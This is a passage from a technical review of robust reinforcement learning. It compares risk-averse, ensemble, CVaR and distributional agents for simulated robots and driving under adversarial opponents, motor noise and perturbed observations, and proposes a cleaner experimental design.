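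Adversarial training is also unstable because each player's policy changes while the other is learning. A strong opponent can prevent the protagonist from learning anything, so Wu and colleagues cap the opponent's force in each task.

### The risk-averse driver

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) argued that an opponent trained only to lower the average reward may not specifically seek crashes. They trained a risk-averse driver against a risk-seeking opponent on a simulated speedway. The two took turns controlling the same car, with the driver choosing ten actions and then the opponent choosing one.

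Each player had an ensemble of ten value estimates, which shared most of one network. In training, the driver scored an action by its estimated value minus 0.1 times the variance of the ten estimates, while the opponent added the same term. Driving well earned small rewards, while damaging the car or getting stuck brought a penalty of 2.5. The driver trained alone for the first 550,000 steps because it could not earn any reward if the opponent was present from the start.

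The table gives the average penalty per episode for crashing and getting stuck. A score of −2.5 means one such event in every episode.

| Driver | No interference | Random interference | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble trained with random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| The same, with the variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
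| Ensemble trained with an opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| The same, with the variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With both a variance penalty and training against an opponent, the driver had about one event in 25 episodes against a trained opponent, while plain DQN had more than one per episode. The ensemble trained with random interference scored −2.1 against the trained opponent. Adding only the variance penalty barely improved the score, to −2.0, and adding only training with an opponent improved it to −1.0. Adding both improved it to −0.1.

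Two details of the design count against crediting the improvement to the driver's risk aversion. First, the variance terms changed both players at once, so the improvement could have come from a more dangerous opponent as much as from a more careful driver. Second, the driver's learning targets did not include the variance penalty, and in testing it chose actions by the average of its ten estimates, without the penalty. The penalty therefore changed only which actions the driver tried in training. This makes it a form of directed exploration, although the method's name suggests a different objective.

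The variance also measured disagreement between the estimates, which reflects epistemic uncertainty rather than the spread of returns. The table has no margins of error. Pan and colleagues also do not say whether they trained a new opponent against each finished driver. This matters because an opponent that learned to exploit one driver may be weaker against another.

### Optimism against an opponent

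In UACER, the agent and its opponent each add a weighted standard deviation of their critics' estimates to the average. The weight starts at 1 and falls exponentially to almost zero. Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks with five runs each. The opponent pushed on the pole in the cartpole task and on the robot's feet or torso in the others.

In their final test, they froze each trained protagonist, trained a new opponent against it, and measured the protagonist's return. This was a stricter test than reusing an old opponent.

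| Task | UACER | Best of four earlier adversarial methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 335 | 111 |
| Walker | 342 | 258 |
| Hopper | 97 | 15 |
| Cheetah | 313 | 293 |

The advantage in Cheetah is smaller than the variation between runs, but the advantages in the other environments are substantial. Wu and colleagues left ordinary SAC out of this test because it has no adversarial component. But a tester can train an opponent against any frozen policy, and including SAC would have shown whether adversarial training itself helped.

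A separate test on the Hopper task varied only the weight on ensemble disagreement and measured returns under changes to environment properties such as mass and friction. A decreasing weight produced more robust agents than a constant weight of 0 or 1. All of these agents were trained for high mean return, so risk aversion did not cause the difference. Exploration may not be the only cause either, because the optimistic estimates were also used in the learning targets.

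Pan and colleagues' driver and UACER's protagonist both became more robust, although the driver avoided disagreement in training and the protagonist sought it. The studies used different tasks, learning algorithms and opponents, so they do not show which approach is better. In both, the opponent kept causing bad outcomes, so even the cautious driver could not avoid them altogether.

### CVaR and unreliable motors

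In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) tested the effect of the objective more directly. They trained three simulated robots to walk or run without falling. The critic represented the distribution of returns with 51 samples, and the actor learned to raise the CVaR of those samples. Every agent explored by adding the same amount of random noise to its actions, so the exploration rule could not explain differences between them.

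After training, they added random noise to the motor forces at four levels, including zero, to imitate imperfect motors. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs. On a two-legged walker, the risk-averse agents beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. A risk level of 90% did best on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and a level of 50% did best on another walker. (Their α runs the other way, so they report these settings as 0.1 and 0.5.)

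The results support mild risk aversion, but the adversary interpretation of CVaR probably does not explain them. At a risk level of 90%, the guarantee covers only changes that make no outcome more than 1.11 times as likely. The same settings also did best without added noise, which suggests that the CVaR objective helped the agents learn better policies in general. The disturbances were also random, and an adversary that waits until a robot is off balance can do far more damage with the same force.

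An agent can defend itself against an opponent that sometimes controls its actions by staying where a single bad action does little harm. Suppose the opponent controls one step in ten on the cliff grid. It can push the agent over the cliff from the row next to it, but if the agent walks one row further away, it can move back after a push before the next one comes. This route takes 15 steps instead of 13 and is safe except at the start square, which borders the cliff. An agent learns to take it if something in its training, such as an opponent or its own random actions, lowers the return it expects from walking along the edge.

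### Altered observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the standard formal model of attacks on what an agent perceives, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each true state s, the adversary shows the agent some other state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The agent chooses its action for ŝ, but the environment responds according to s. The value of a fixed policy π against the strongest adversary satisfies

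V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

where the sums run over actions a and next states s′, and p is the probability of a transition.

Repeated updates with this equation converge, so a designer can calculate how badly a given policy could do. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that, unlike in ordinary decision processes, a policy that acts at random can be better than any deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state.

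The labelled levers illustrate both results. Suppose L = 2,000, so the safe lever is worth 1 and the risky lever is worth −0.002 on average, and suppose the attacker can swap the labels at will.

| Policy | Worst mean, safe lever on the left | Worst mean, safe lever on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the labels | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Always pull the left lever | 1 | −0.002 |
| Toss a coin | 0.499 | 0.499 |

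Following the labels is the best policy unless there is an attacker, in which case it is the worst. Always pulling the left lever is best in one layout and always pulling the right lever is best in the other, but no policy achieves 1 in both. Tossing a coin ignores the labels, which raises the worst case but gives up half the benefit of honest labels.

A CVaR objective over returns gives no guarantee against this threat. At L = 500, a CVaR agent that relies on the labels would receive a payoff of 1 with certainty if they were correct. When the attacker swaps them, the agent gambles every time, and its true CVaR at α = 1% is −48.2. The adversary in the CVaR equivalence can only multiply the probabilities of existing outcomes by a finite factor. The attacker raises the probability of a catastrophe under this agent's policy from zero to 0.1%, which no finite factor can do, so the guarantee fails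 at every risk level above zero.

Caution can still help by accident. An agent that learned to keep two metres from a wall because of gusts of wind can tolerate a one-metre error in its estimated position. But the protection depends on the size of the margin, and the CVaR calculation that set the margin did not account for sensor errors.

Zhang and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, based on how much the agent's behaviour changes when its observations do. The attacker's effect on the value of any state is at most

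2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward in absolute value) × D

D is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted observation can cause, measured by total variation distance. An agent whose action probabilities barely change across the permitted observations is therefore robust, whether it maximizes the mean or CVaR.

The bound is loose in long tasks. At γ = 0.99 with rewards between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100, but the factor in front of D is 19,802, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.5%. It is more useful as a reason to penalise, during training, the largest change in behaviour that a permitted observation could cause. Zhang and colleagues report that this penalty made PPO, DDPG and DQN agents much more robust across ten environments, whereas training on attacked observations was often unstable or ineffective. In an earlier study, such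 training raised the score under attack in the Atari game Pong only from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to 21.

### Training on noisy observations

The agents in those experiments learned from clean observations, but a robot with a faulty camera has noisy ones from the start. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied whether distributional agents learn better from noisy observations in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*. They compared DQN with C51 and QR-DQN, and SAC with a version that uses the C51 loss, under both random noise and small adversarial changes. They measured each agent's final return as a percentage of its return when trained without noise.

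The table shows the results for the largest adversarial changes on four tasks and for a middle setting on Ant, a four-legged robot.

| Task | Agent that learns only the mean | C51 or SAC with the C51 loss | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | about 0% | 48% | – |
| Humanoid stand-up | 82% | 87% | – |
| CartPole | 19% | 71% | 25% |
| Breakout | about 0% | 6% | 133% |
| Q*bert | 6% | – | 33% |

Distributional agents were usually more robust than DQN, with C51 best by a wide margin on CartPole and QR-DQN best by a wide margin on Breakout. But under a smaller adversarial perturbation on CartPole, QR-DQN retained 26% of its return, while DQN retained 35%. Under random noise, both distributional methods beat DQN on CartPole and Breakout. The evidence is strongest for CartPole, with 200 runs per method. The Atari results, including the 133% figure, are less reliable because they rest on only three.

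Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to more stable learning. Ordinary value learning uses a squared error, so a badly corrupted observation can produce a huge update. C51 limits how strongly a change in the observation can affect its loss, however large the noise. The proof of this limit does not cover QR-DQN. In the Ant and humanoid experiments, SAC had larger gradients under attack than its distributional version, and in one case SAC's gradients diverged.

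C51 and QR-DQN in their standard forms choose the action with the highest mean return, so this explanation does not involve risk aversion, and these experiments do not test whether CVaR protects an agent with noisy observations. They do imply that a researcher who compares a distributional CVaR agent with plain DQN could attribute a benefit to the risk measure when it comes from the loss function.

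### Testing with thousands of attackers

A defence can look strong because the attackers in the test were weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested each agent against 2,328 attackers, which are programs that learn to choose small changes to a robot's observations. Most earlier work used between 30 and about 200. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence often produced weak ones against another, so an evaluator has to search for the best settings again for each agent.

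The comparison covered six defences, all trained with PPO for two million steps. The table shows four of them, giving each one's return without an attack and then its return under the strongest attack.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Training with a learned opponent (SA-ATLA) | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
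| Learned worst-case values (WocaR-RL) | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Some of the earlier defences failed when Andam and colleagues tested them. This may be partly because the team tested each method alone, whereas earlier studies often combined the methods with the smoothness penalty.

Advis, the paper's own method, uses data from normal training to estimate the agent's return under attack. It bounds how far an attacker could shift the agent's actions, then uses importance sampling to give more weight to trajectories with actions that an attacker would favour. One version penalizes any drop from the normal return to this estimate. To keep the weights from varying too widely, Advis uses short stretches of each trajectory and gradually increases the strength of the assumed attack. It had the highest worst-case return on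 all three robots, but without an attack its return was 27% lower than the smoothness penalty's on Hopper and 25% lower on Walker2d.

Averages across attackers can hide a serious weakness. In one comparison of five agents, the mean and the median both ranked an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers above one that never did. Andam and colleagues recommend scoring trained agents by their CVaR across attackers, which is the average return against the strongest fraction α of them. Agents trained on any objective can be scored this way. The choice of α matters here as well. On Walker2d, Advis beat the smoothness penalty when α was 2% or less and lost to it at higher values up to 10%.

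Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack and summarized them by the interquartile mean, which drops the worst quarter, so the scores can miss rare catastrophes. An attack that made a robot fall in one episode out of five might not change the score at all. They also chose each method's settings by its results against the full set of attackers, so the final scores probably overstate every method's robustness somewhat.

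### Exploration and objective under attack

None of these studies compares risk-averse, ensemble and epsilon-greedy agents under the same attacks while varying exploration and objective separately. The table lists what each study varied.

| Study | Disturbance | Objective | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Opponent takes some actions | Mean for every driver | Varied, but together with the opponent's behaviour |
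| Singh and colleagues | Random noise in the motors | Mean or CVaR | Same rule for every agent |
| Wu and colleagues | Opponent applies forces | Mean against an opponent | Varied, but together with the learning targets |
| Sun and colleagues | Noisy or attacked observations in training | Mean, with different loss functions | Not studied |
| Andam and colleagues | Attacked observations in use | Several robust objectives | Not studied |

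The study of motor noise best isolates the effect of the objective, though only partly, and it has no attacker. Pan and colleagues come closest to a full comparison under attack. They include plain DQN and ensembles with and without the variance terms, and all their agents took random actions on the same kind of schedule. However, none of their driving agents maximized CVaR or any other risk-averse objective when tested.

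A suitable experiment would freeze the four agents of the two-by-two design and switch off their random actions and optimism. The experimenter would then train new attackers against each agent, with the same limits and number of attempts, and repeat the test for each of the three threats. The experimenter would also need to record how many catastrophes each agent met in training, since without that count a failure caused by missing data could be mistaken for a lack of robustness.
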